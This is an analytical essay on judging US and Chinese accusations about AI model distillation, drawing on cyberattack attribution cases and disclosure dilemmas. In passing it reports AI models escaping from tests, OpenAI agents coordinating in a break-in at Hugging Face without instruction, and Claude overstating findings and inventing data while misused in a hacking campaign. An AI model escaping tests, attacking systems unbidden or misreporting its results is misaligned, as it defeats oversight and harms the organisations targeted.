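American accusations that Chinese companies trained their models on Claude and GPT have come from two companies and several parts of the US government. Anthropic published the first detailed accusations of the year on 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It alleged that three Chinese laboratories had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, or about 1 per cent, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

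Anthropic said it had matched IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure patterns, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. It said the metadata in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. This is the right sort of evidence for attribution, but Anthropic published none of the underlying records. It printed one prompt, which only "approximates" those it had seen and asks for expert data analysis in words that a consultant might use.

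Anthropic can publish more when it wants to. Its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, lists the web domains, a network address and the app names behind a network of deceptive dating apps, so others can look for the same operator. The report's case study of Alibaba gives totals and methods instead.

Outsiders can at least check those totals against one another. In its June letter about Alibaba, which Constantin (2026) covered in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, Anthropic counted nearly 29 million exchanges in the 45 days to 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. Anthropic's total for May to July was over 151 million. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million of those exchanges came after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. Alibaba's daily traffic would then have more than tripled, which is possible, since Anthropic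 reported a peak of nearly 3 million a day. The other explanation is that Anthropic later linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. The case study does not reconcile the two figures, and a sentence explaining the difference would have made both more believable.

Anthropic has a clear stake in the accusation. It supports export controls on AI chips, and its February post argued that distillation strengthens the case for them. Critics of the controls often cite rapid Chinese progress as proof that they don't work. If that progress came from copying Claude, the critics lose an argument and Anthropic's products look indispensable. Anthropic also agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The settlement makes the word "theft" ironic, but it has no bearing on whether 24,000 fake accounts existed. Some coverage also worded the charge differently from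 the February post. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused the laboratories of breaking "corporate law", but the company's quoted statement alleged breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

Hours after Michael Kratsios made his charge against Moonshot in July, a Bloomberg interviewer asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about the Chinese model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*, he said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs. Supporting the charge would not have hurt OpenAI, so his restraint suggests that the company does not accuse Chinese rivals automatically. That adds a little weight to its 30 September accusation of wide-scale distillation by Moonshot, which Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. But Johnson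 (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence that people associated with Moonshot were behind parts of the campaign.

Moonshot's best public reply came from an employee, Randy Xian, quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). He wrote that Fable had gone public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, so if the accusation were true, Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in just 15 days. This is a much better denial than "slander" because anyone can check the dates. It works well against the claim that Moonshot built Kimi K3 from Fable, but less well against the narrower charge that Moonshot used some of Fable's answers late in training. Developers usually train a model on a vast body of text first and refine it on selected examples near the end, and two weeks could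 be enough to add some of Fable's answers at that later stage.

The US government made roughly the narrower charge on 8 September, when the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on what the NSA called "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns" by Chinese companies against American ones. According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies alleged that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for Kimi K3 and used such data to refine the model through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They also accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) described the advisory as more detailed than earlier accusations and quoted its finding that the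 campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness".

If the three agencies mainly repeated what Anthropic and OpenAI had told them, the accusation has fewer than five independent sources. Caixin Global wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had "heavily championed" the investigation, and in June the White House had told agencies to work with private companies against distillation. The agencies may also have had their own intelligence. If they did, saying which findings came from it would have strengthened the advisory, even without revealing how they got it. Powell cited four sources for the mobile laboratories, but they turned out to be much weaker evidence than that number suggested.

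**Washington's stake** goes beyond protecting two companies. On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", the Associated Press reported. Distillation is a convenient explanation for the quality of Chinese models if an official wants to reassure Americans about their lead. The timing is harder to interpret. The White House circulated its April memo a few weeks before Donald Trump was due in Beijing, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and the September advisory preceded planned talks with Xi Jinping. The administration may have wanted a bargaining chip. But an accusation just before a summit can also spoil it, which gives a government some reason to be sure of its facts.

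Beijing replied through two ministries. A foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, rejected "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed Chinese progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry also called the charges groundless, but added that distillation is a common and neutral practice used by developers worldwide, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper *Global Times*. The ministry had made the same two points in July, when, according to CSET's translation, it also asserted that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

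"We did not do it" and "everyone does it" can both be true, and lawyers often argue both at once. Still, the ministry would have less need of the second argument if it were sure that no Chinese company had distilled Claude. This is weak evidence, because the ministry may not know what Moonshot did, and a general defence of distillation protects every Chinese developer whatever the facts. The ministry never said that a Chinese company had distilled an American model, so its statement is not an admission.

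The second argument also fails to address Anthropic's complaint, which is about fake accounts, stolen payment cards and access from a country it does not serve. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method and says it distils its own models. American companies that learn from a downloadable Chinese model need none of these things, so the charge of a double standard is weaker than it looks. The charge has some force against American officials who use "distillation" as if it meant theft. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face similarly asked policymakers, in a joint letter in July, not to confuse ordinary development methods with taking data without permission. These companies have interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips on which open models run.

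| Claim | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| Thousands of fake accounts used Claude in a coordinated way | Anthropic; in part, cloud and payment companies |
| The accounts belonged to Moonshot, Alibaba or another named laboratory | Anthropic and the laboratory; others only if Anthropic shares its records |
| Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable's answers | Moonshot; outsiders can look for hints in the model's behaviour |
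| The Chinese government probably knew | The Chinese government and perhaps American intelligence |
| Kimi K3 appeared about two weeks after Fable | Anyone |
| American companies distilled Chinese models | The American companies, which the ministry did not name |

On this evidence, Chinese laboratories probably used Claude on a large scale through fake accounts. Anthropic gave specific figures and methods, OpenAI reported similar activity, and Chinese academics found signs of distillation in Chinese models. The charge that Fable's answers shaped Kimi K3 is plausible but unproven. The claim about what the Chinese government knew rests on the word of the three agencies.

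### Safety as a disguise, and secrecy as a warning sign

Beijing's most developed argument about American motives appeared on 30 August 2026, when Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel of the state broadcaster CCTV, published a long essay on Anthropic, which ChinaTalk excerpted in translation. The channel argues that Washington has labelled Chinese models "safety threats" because they are cheaper and more open, and that Anthropic presents commercial competition as safety when it treats users in some regions differently. It adds that if an American company writes the rules, its competitors will always be judged "unsafe", and therefore calls for a scientific definition of a safety threat that both sides can accept.

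Some American writing supports the suspicion. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article by a former State Department official, recommends both testing Chinese models for security flaws and taking "direct action to degrade China's AI developers". A Chinese reader can reasonably doubt that its author would welcome a clean result. But the Yuyuan Tantian argument doesn't show that any particular finding is false, since a model can be cheap, open and easy to misuse at the same time. The state broadcaster also has the kind of interest it criticises, because buyers who regard American safety claims as disguised protectionism will buy more Chinese models.

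Chinese state media have also presented competition as safety. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to analyse its logs. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that the model had "saved the day". Dwarkesh Patel, an American podcaster who read the technical reports closely, found no evidence that open models had provided significant defence during the attack, and ChinaTalk concluded that GLM-5.2 had mostly helped with the investigation afterwards. Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, said the main lesson was not simply that Chinese models had beaten American ones. His remark is stronger evidence than Xinhua's headline because it went against the patriotic story. He also said that companies will need dedicated security agents, but that advice deserves the usual scepticism because he sells security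 products.

The corresponding American argument is that Chinese developers publish too little to deserve trust. According to an article in Just Security, American developers test rigorously and document extensively, while Chinese developers "do neither". The claim about Chinese developers is too sweeping, because anyone can download and examine Kimi K3, while Anthropic does not allow this with Claude. But outsiders cannot work out from the weights everything that went wrong in training and testing, so they still need the developer's own account. The article's criticism of the US government is more convincing. According to the article, government testers examined DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department could not decide what to do.

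American openness also has gaps. Chen and Li cite a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic declined to give its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release. Publishing little leaves outsiders uncertain, but it is not itself evidence of danger, even if an accuser assumes the worst.

If observers count disclosed incidents without asking how much each company discloses, they reward silence, and companies in both countries will learn to admit less. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had escaped from tests, and some Chinese commentators presented OpenAI's case as another example of dangerous American AI losing control. A Chinese laboratory that had a similar escape and kept quiet would have avoided that criticism.

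### Questions to ask about any accuser

- What does it gain if people believe the claim? Look for a request that comes with the accusation, such as a ban, sanctions, new funding or looser rules. The closer the request is to what the accuser wanted anyway, the more the claim needs evidence that others can check.
- What is its record? Use the record of the particular agency or company on similar claims, and include accusations that it quietly dropped. China's internet regulator has never followed up its charge against Nvidia's H20 with a public finding, but that is no reason to distrust a different Chinese agency that names exact software versions.
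- What would an error cost it, and how soon? A named company that publishes a testable detail can lose customers within days. An anonymous official who cites secret information may have left office before anyone learns the truth. Ask also whether the accuser has ever corrected itself in public.
- Does it publish findings against its own side? Researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences did so when they reported signs of distillation in Chinese models. An organisation that finds faults only abroad may be right about each of them, but its silence about faults at home tells an outsider nothing.

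## Reading the evidence an accuser publishes: lessons from cyberattacks

An accuser's motives help a reader decide how much evidence to ask for. The investigators who trace cyberattacks have the most practice at judging the evidence itself. Since the late 1990s they have blamed break-ins on Russia, China, North Korea and the United States, with support ranging from files that anyone could test to little more than a press release. In 2018, planted clues led some of them to suspect North Korea of an attack for which the United States later charged Russian officers.

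### How investigators trace an attack

An investigation usually starts with an indicator of compromise, a technical trace that lets others check whether the same attacker reached their systems. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes three kinds: simple items such as an internet address, computed ones such as the hash of a malicious file, and patterns of behaviour that recur across break-ins.

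The investigators then take the malicious software apart and compare it with older samples, because attackers reuse code to save effort. They look at the servers that sent it instructions, which attackers also reuse, and at who rented or registered them. They study the operators' working hours, the language settings on their machines, the slang in their file names and, above all, their mistakes. They also ask what the intruders wanted. Stolen card numbers suggest criminals, while one espionage program that came to light in 2014 searched its victims' files for "NATO", which suggests state espionage.

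These traces seldom show who gave the order. To find that out, investigators need a wider range of sources, which intelligence officers call a wider aperture. In 1998 the American government discovered that intruders were copying files from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities, a campaign known as Moonlight Maze. Its investigators combined the computer traces with intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked past overhead pictures of suspect buildings for recently installed communications equipment. Rid and Buchanan write that the investigators could attribute the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty only with these extra sources.

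The last step in attribution is a judgement, and it is usually the least certain step. Rid and Buchanan separate the question of how an attack worked from the questions of what kind of operation it was, who ran it and why. A log file can be enough to show how the attack worked. Deciding who ran it and why means weighing competing hypotheses, and technical detail about the malware, even a hundred pages of it, does not make the answer any firmer.

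Prejudice distorts judgment most at this last step. Rid and Buchanan give an invented example in which Saudi investigators trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume that Iran directed them, although the evidence implicates only the activists. An American investigator who traces fake accounts to a Chinese company may just as quickly assume that the Chinese state is behind them. A Chinese investigator who finds hidden code in an American product may suspect the CIA.

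### Traces that are cheap to fake

Accusers often cite hackers' working hours as evidence. When the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers in 2014, it noted that their servers were active during Shanghai office hours, with a lull at lunchtime. Chinese investigators used the same argument in 2022, when they accused the NSA of hacking a university in Xi'an. They wrote that nearly all the activity fell within American office hours and that it stopped on American public holidays. Rid and Buchanan warn that such patterns are easy to fake, so they lend both accusations the same modest support.

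Code shared between two cyberattacks is weak evidence that the same group was behind both if anyone can download it, and stronger evidence if few people have it. Investigators were fairly sure that one team had written both Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, and the spying program Duqu, because Duqu's makers evidently had Stuxnet's original source code and nobody else was known to have it.

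An intruder's personal mistakes are stronger evidence. In 2014 the American security company CrowdStrike was following an intruder who used the name "cpyy". Its researcher Nathaniel Hartley connected the name to a man called Chen Ping through registration records, then found his blogs and an online photo album. Pictures in a folder labelled "office" matched a building in Shanghai that housed a unit of the Chinese army. A forger would have had to build that personal history before anyone was looking for it. But Rid and Buchanan found that some leading security companies, including FireEye and Kaspersky, were wary of evidence about individuals.

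Expensive preparation is the hardest evidence to fake. Whoever wrote Stuxnet had to test it on centrifuges of the type Iran used, which few governments could obtain. Amateurs could not fake access to those centrifuges, although a state can pretend to be a group of amateurs.

Rid and Buchanan rate the first two traces below as easy to fake. The other ratings are a judgement from past cases.

| Trace | What it suggests | Cost of faking it |
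|---|---|---|
| Language settings, words in the code | The author's language | Low |
| Working hours | The operators' time zone | Low |
| Code shared with older malware | A common author | Low if the code is public, high if only its author has it |
| Servers shared with older attacks | A common operator | Moderate, since the forger needs access to the same servers |
| Personal accounts and old photographs | A named individual | High |
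| Rare equipment or knowledge of the target | A rich and patient attacker | High |
| Intercepted messages, human sources | Who gave the order | High, but outsiders can't see them |

A language model's statement about who made it, such as the Qwen model's output identifying itself as Claude, belongs near the top of this table because someone could train a model to produce such a statement with a few thousand planted sentences.

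The accused's reaction to a published report can also be evidence. Rid and Buchanan recount that one Spanish-language spying operation shut down within an hour of Kaspersky's report on it. When the American company Mandiant exposed a Chinese army unit in February 2013, the activity it had described stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level for months. A sudden shutdown suggests that the investigators found a real operation, but it doesn't identify who ran it.

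### Sony Pictures: right, but poorly supported

In November 2014 hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures and published its private files. The studio was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about killing the leader of North Korea. On 19 December the FBI blamed the North Korean government in a press release that contained all the evidence it offered. *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (Eichensehr, 2020) summarises that evidence as similarities to earlier North Korean attacks in code, encryption and deletion methods, and an overlap in the servers used.

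The British foreign secretary condemned North Korea the same day, but security experts were less convinced. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, called the evidence tenuous. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor at Harvard, pointed out that it showed only a resemblance to earlier attacks attributed to North Korea, which another state might be imitating. If the earlier attributions were wrong, this one was too. Norse, a security company, suggested that a resentful former employee was responsible. North Korea denied responsibility and offered a joint investigation.

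In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, added that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to disguise their connections, revealing internet addresses that only North Korea used. This was better evidence because it rested on a mistake rather than a resemblance, but the public still had to take his word for who used the addresses. Later that month the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010. If so, the government had good reason to be confident and to keep the basis for its confidence secret.

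The full case became public in September 2018, nearly four years after the attack, when American prosecutors unsealed a criminal complaint charging a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over Sony and several other attacks. The complaint ran to 179 pages and was dated June, according to Courthouse News. PBS NewsHour's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018) says the other attacks included the theft of $81 million from a bank in Bangladesh and the WannaCry virus, which hit hundreds of thousands of computers. IELR Blog's *U.S. Unseals Criminal Complaint Against N. Korean Programmer for Cyber Attacks* notes that the complaint includes email and alias accounts that Park allegedly used, and that Mandiant helped with the investigation.

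In a sworn statement, an FBI agent traced how those alias accounts overlapped with accounts in Park's own name, which he had used for a job at a North Korean front company in China. Email and social media companies held the records, and many dated from before the attack, so planting them would have required planning years ahead.

The complaint gave readers only the agent's description of the records. North Korea replied that Park did not exist, and no court has tried him. Eichensehr notes that the International Court of Justice generally gives no weight to the charges in an indictment because they are only one party's allegations. Still, unlike the 2014 statement, the complaint was specific enough for other investigators to compare with their own files. The former employee whom Norse suspected no longer features in accounts of the attack. The FBI was very probably right in December 2014,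 but it had not shown this, as the sceptics said.

### Olympic Destroyer: a forged signature

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disabled the organisers' Wi-Fi, website and ticketing. Within days, security companies had found parts of the code that resembled the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups. The closest match was with Lazarus, the North Korean group that American investigators blame for the attack on Sony.

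The match was in a small block of data called the Rich header. Microsoft's programming tools add it to the programs they build to record which versions of the tools were used. Few programmers know it is there, so investigators had treated it as reliable evidence of a program's origin. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that the header in the Olympic malware exactly matched one from a Lazarus program and nothing else in its very large collection.

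Other evidence did not fit Lazarus well, including the attackers' behavior at a South Korean site that Kaspersky's staff had visited. The analysts therefore compared the header with the program's code. The header recorded an old version of Microsoft's tools, but the code had clearly been built with a much newer one. Somebody had copied the header from a Lazarus file. Kaspersky published this in March 2018, and anyone with the two files could repeat the comparison.

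The method applies well beyond this case. The forger had changed one trace but not a second that should have matched it. An investigator of an AI incident can look for the same kind of mismatch, for instance by checking whether the times in a leaked transcript match the developer's billing records, which a forger would probably not think to alter.

The evidence against Russia was separate from the evidence that cleared North Korea. According to Andy Greenberg's 2019 account in *Wired*, Michael Matonis, an analyst at FireEye, traced the servers behind an infected document to an address that hackers had used against American state election systems in 2016. American prosecutors had already charged officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over those attacks. In October 2020 a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six named officers of a GRU unit and alleged that they had made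 the Olympic malware imitate Lazarus. Russia had a motive, since the Olympic authorities had banned its national team for doping. It denied the charge, and none of the six has faced trial.

Kaspersky named no government, although it noted similarities to a Russian-speaking group. Its finding was still awkward for Russia, its home country, because it removed the most convenient suspect. That makes the company's good faith easier to accept, but readers did not have to trust the company, because the files were public.

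### China's counter-accusations

Chinese organisations have published their own attributions for years. Eichensehr cites one from March 2020, in which the security company Qihoo 360 accused the CIA of hacking Chinese targets for eleven years. The best-known attributions concern Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group that had hacked into American infrastructure, including in Guam.

In May 2023, Microsoft and the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand said that a hacking group worked for the Chinese state. The agencies published file hashes and other indicators so that network owners could look for the same intruder, but they did not publish the evidence linking the intruder to the Chinese state. Because the five countries share intelligence, their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent findings would be.

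China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center answered in three reports between April and October 2024, written with Qihoo 360 and a state laboratory. The first argued that Volt Typhoon was really a criminal gang behind a ransomware program called Dark Power, based on internet addresses that appeared in private companies' research on both. Shared addresses are legitimate evidence, and outsiders could look these up, but they are weak evidence here because Volt Typhoon worked through other people's hijacked routers, which several intruders can use at once.

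The later reports alleged that American agencies had invented the threat to win larger budgets and the renewal of a surveillance law. They also pointed to Marble, a CIA tool that WikiLeaks had exposed in 2017, which could help disguise the origin of malware and contained samples of Chinese, Russian, Korean, Arabic and Persian text. Marble is real and is a fair reason to distrust foreign words in a malicious file. It shows that the CIA could plant false clues, but not that it did so in the Volt Typhoon case.

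Two months before the first of these reports, Dakota Cary of the American security company SentinelOne reviewed China's accusations of American hacking. He found that they relied heavily on leaked American documents and rarely offered new technical evidence. The Volt Typhoon reports mostly fit that description. The theory that the intruder was invented also conflicts with the account of at least one named victim. In 2025, a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, and the security company Dragos described an intrusion at the utility that had lasted more than 300 days.

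The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had come close to admitting the attacks at a meeting in Geneva the previous December by linking the attacks to American support for Taiwan. This would be an important admission, but the newspaper's sources were unnamed, the remarks were indirect and the American side supplied the interpretation.

China later made a stronger claim. On 19 October 2025 the Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which generates and broadcasts the country's official time. It alleged that the NSA started with staff members' phones in March 2022, entered the centre's computers the following year and then used 42 specialised tools. The ministry said it had irrefutable evidence. Its post was mainly narrative, but on the same day China's national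 computer emergency team published a technical analysis that gave a sequence of dates, named the main tools and compared one of them with DanderSpritz, an NSA toolkit that unknown hackers had leaked in 2017.

By Cary's measure this was an improvement, since the analysis described new software from a particular network. Anyone can compare the description with the leaked toolkit. But the leak made the toolkit available to everyone, so a resemblance to it is much weaker evidence of NSA involvement than Duqu's resemblance to Stuxnet was of a common author. The ministry also used the same working-hours argument when it observed that the attacks came mostly at night in Beijing, which is daytime in America.

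The American response did not help outsiders judge the accusation. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny it, and the US embassy called China the most active and persistent cyber threat. The accusation is plausible, because spying on foreign networks is part of the NSA's job, but no laboratory outside China has publicly confirmed it. China could make the accusation much stronger by giving the malicious files to investigators in a country that neither side controls.

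### What governments have agreed to, and what some refuse

Governments accept in principle that accusations need support. In a United Nations (2015) report, experts from twenty countries, including China, Russia and the United States, noted that accusations of wrongful acts against states "should be substantiated". They added that a trail leading to a country's territory or computers may not be enough to blame its government. In a 2021 report for the United Nations, a second group of experts advised a victim state to consider the incident's technical features, its scale and impact, the wider context and the results of talks with the other state, all "supported by substantiated facts". They also encouraged the two governments to consult each other, and to substantiate their findings before reaching a conclusion.

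The experts wrote "should" rather than "must", and they did not specify who should see the facts. A government could collect extensive evidence, show it to nobody, and still claim to have met the standard.

To close that gap, Eichensehr, an American law professor, proposes a legal duty for states that publicly blame another state for a cyberattack. They would have to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check the charge, either by repeating the analysis with the accuser's material or by combining that material with what they already know. Her model is Mandiant's 2013 report on the Chinese army unit, which included technical appendices that other companies could use. States would not have to make accusations, but every public accusation would have to meet this minimum, even if it led only to embarrassment, and graver charges would need more evidence.

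She gives an example of what can go wrong without such a rule. The power fails in a city, and its government falsely blames a foreign cyberattack without offering evidence, so the accused state has nothing specific to refute. The accuser can then argue that the supposed attack shows states regard power grids as fair targets, and attack one itself.

The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands reject any such duty and hold that publishing evidence is a policy choice. Eichensehr concedes that they are probably right about current law, at least for cyberattacks that fall short of an armed attack. A practice becomes customary international law only when states follow it out of a sense of legal obligation. These governments often publish evidence, but calling it voluntary tends to keep the practice from becoming law.

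These governments have not explained their reasons in detail, so Eichensehr infers them. One is that they want to protect secret sources. She replies that detailed American indictments and the work of private companies show how much an accuser can reveal without exposing a source. Another is that they fear a legal standard would require more evidence than they publish now. She answers that those who move first will get to set the standard, and that a country as active in cyberspace as the United States should want protection against false charges. In an article for Just Security, she adds a comparison with American regulators, who are more careful because they have to publish the record behind a new rule.

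She acknowledges that her proposal has costs. Governments would probably make fewer accusations, and victims without good investigators would find it harder to make any, although an international attribution body might help them. The NSA and China's Ministry of State Security also seem unlikely to change their practice because of a custom that nobody enforces. But readers can apply the cross-checking standard without a treaty, by considering whether someone who distrusts the accuser could use the published material to catch a mistake.

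Allies often don't apply that test. When several governments blamed Russia for cyberattacks on Georgia in 2020, the Czech foreign ministry said it lacked the primary forensic evidence but had "no reason to doubt" its allies. An accusation that relies on this kind of trust will persuade few people outside the alliance, and most of the world is outside it in a dispute between Washington and Beijing.

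### Why an accuser may hold good evidence back

Publishing evidence can cost a government the source it came from, but withholding evidence makes an accusation harder to believe. If the NSA was watching the Sony hackers from inside North Korea's networks, publishing a full account in 2014 would have shown North Korea where to look. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that states often want to reveal what they know about others' violations but hold back for fear of exposing how they learned it. Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations* applies this argument to American charges against Russia over nuclear tests and against Iran over attacks on oil tankers.

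An accuser can sometimes show one source and hide another. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States displayed aerial photographs of the Soviet missiles at the United Nations, and these were enough to persuade people. According to War on the Rocks, the world learned only later that Washington and London had also relied on Oleg Penkovsky, an officer in Soviet military intelligence.

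An accuser could also give its secret evidence to a trusted go-between. Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, argue that a properly equipped international agency can receive secret material about a nuclear violation, analyse it and act on it while keeping it confidential. No comparable agency exists for AI.

A missing piece of evidence therefore has two possible explanations, and some invented figures illustrate how much it should change a reader's confidence. Suppose an accuser is equally likely to have strong or weak evidence. Half of the accusers with strong evidence publish it, and one in ten of those with weak evidence publishes something that looks strong. If an accuser publishes nothing, the chance that it has strong evidence falls from 50 to about 36 per cent. Now suppose instead that strong evidence usually comes from sources the accuser wants to protect, so only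 one in ten of those who have it publishes, and that nobody passes off weak evidence as strong. The chance then falls only to about 47 per cent. Silence lowers confidence in both cases, but it comes nowhere near showing that the accuser has nothing. It never raises confidence either, so the claim "we can't tell you how we know" does not count as evidence for the accusation.

Governments may also choose not to accuse anyone. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that exposing violations can weaken a rule by revealing how many states break it and making the violators look more threatening to their neighbours. Governments that understand this choose which cases to publicise. Edwards and Axelrod (2017) use a mathematical model of cyber conflict to show that a victim's best response depends on how much it knows and how vulnerable the attacker is, and that tolerating the attack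 is sometimes best. So the lack of a public complaint from Beijing or Washington is poor evidence that no AI incident took place.

AI companies have a weaker excuse than spy agencies for withholding evidence, because their evidence is mostly their own logs, and publishing logs doesn't expose informants to arrest. The companies still need to protect customers' privacy and avoid teaching attackers how to evade detection. These concerns can justify removing some details, but they seldom justify withholding every detail that outsiders could test.

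### Anthropic's report of November 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying campaign, detected in September, in which hackers used Claude Code against about thirty organisations. The company said it was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. It called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run without substantial human intervention. According to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the technical steps, while people mainly approved or corrected its work. The hackers stole sensitive information from only a few of their targets.

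Anthropic did not identify the victims or explain how it had detected the campaign or connected the hackers with China. It also published no indicators of compromise, which Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, considered the chief omission. Murray wrote in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) that without these indicators, other organisations could not tell whether the same hackers had attacked them. He contrasted the report with a recent advisory on Chinese espionage from the US government and its partners, which contained detailed indicators.

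In Anthropic's defence, the hackers mostly used common open-source tools, which leave few distinctive traces. But they must have connected to Claude through some accounts and IP addresses, and a dated list of those addresses would have given other companies something to search for. Anthropic said it had notified the affected organisations and the authorities, so some outsiders may have seen more than the public did.

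The critics also questioned what AI could do. Several independent researchers doubted that an agent could handle so many steps without help, and Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Anthropic had admitted that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the hackers had to check its claims. This admission partly supports the doubters, but it also makes the rest of the account more believable because it went against the company's interest as a seller of reliable software.

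The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 makes Anthropic's claim that an AI did most of the work in a hacking campaign ten months earlier sound more plausible. OpenAI had launched about 1,200 agents before the break-in, and they worked together although nobody had told them to attack the company. ChinaTalk notes that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation in addition to OpenAI's own. The break-in does not support the attribution of the earlier campaign to China, because an agent's skill does not show who was giving it orders.

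China's foreign ministry replied that the country does not support hacking, but it would have said so whether or not the accusation was true. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its claim that the AI had made thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The company deserves credit for correcting the error openly, but the first figure had made the attack sound far faster than it was, and outsiders had no data they could use to catch the mistake.

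| What Anthropic claimed | What it published in support |
|---|---|
| Hackers misused Claude Code | A detailed account from its own logs, with no logs |
| The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work | The percentage, without the method behind it |
| They targeted about thirty organisations and breached a few | Totals and types of organisation, but no names |
| The Chinese state sponsored them | A statement of high confidence |

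Anthropic is in the best position to know the first three, and a company gains little from inventing the misuse of its own product, although it may exaggerate how capable the product was. The last claim matters most between governments, and it had the least evidence behind it. The report resembles the FBI's first statement on Sony in that it may well be right, but a reader in Beijing or Brasília had no way to check.

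### Technical reports that anyone can produce

Until recently, a long technical report was itself a weak sign of serious work, because someone with rare skills had to spend weeks on it. But in a commentary on the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, which ChinaTalk translated, Qihoo 360 co-founder Zhou Hongyi warned that it is now "far too easy" to generate an analysis that is full of jargon and looks extremely professional. He wanted companies that disclose AI incidents to separate confirmed facts from speculation and to state what still lacks evidence.

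This is good advice, and it applies to Zhou's own company, whose name is on the three Volt Typhoon reports. It also means that outsiders should no longer treat length, diagrams or confident vocabulary as evidence. Checkable details still count, because a language model can invent a file hash but can't put a matching file on a stranger's computer. Readers with technical help can test two or three of these details. Others can look for named people outside the accuser's circle who have done so, and should allow for the possibility that several similar reports come from one prompt.

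### What an accuser can share, from weakest to strongest

Each of a claim's six propositions needs its own grade.

1. **A bare assertion.** "We have information" is the whole of it, as in Michael Kratsios's charge against Moonshot AI. It adds only the speaker's reputation.
2. **A description of the evidence.** The accuser names the kinds of trace it relied on but shows none of them. The FBI did this over Sony in December 2014, and Anthropic did little more in November 2025.
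3. **Specific details.** Names, dates, accounts and a sequence of events give the respondent something to disprove and other investigators something to compare with their own records. The complaint against Park and the indictment of the GRU officers belong here.
4. **A confidential showing.** Outsiders examine the evidence in private and publicly state what they saw. This protects sources, but it persuades sceptics only if some of the outsiders are not the accuser's allies.
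5. **Indicators that others can search for.** Addresses, file hashes and account patterns let possible victims look in their own systems, and a match in an unfriendly country is worth several among friends.
6. **The material itself.** The accuser releases the file, the code or the complete transcripts, with the version and the method, so that anyone can repeat the analysis and publish a different answer. Kaspersky's exposure of the forged header reached this grade, as did Thereallo's account of the marker in Claude Code.

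## Having independent laboratories check: lessons from chemical weapons

A blood sample, unlike a computer file, can't be posted online for anyone to test. Few laboratories can reliably detect a nerve agent in blood, so everyone else has to trust their results. The OPCW, which implements the ban on chemical weapons, has built a procedure to make those results credible to governments that distrust one another. Its findings still meet fierce objections, some of which are good.

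### From sample to report

1. Inspectors collect the samples themselves where they can, and record the place and time. They also take material from clean spots nearby, in case the chemical occurs there anyway. This keeps the accuser and the respondent from choosing what the laboratories see.
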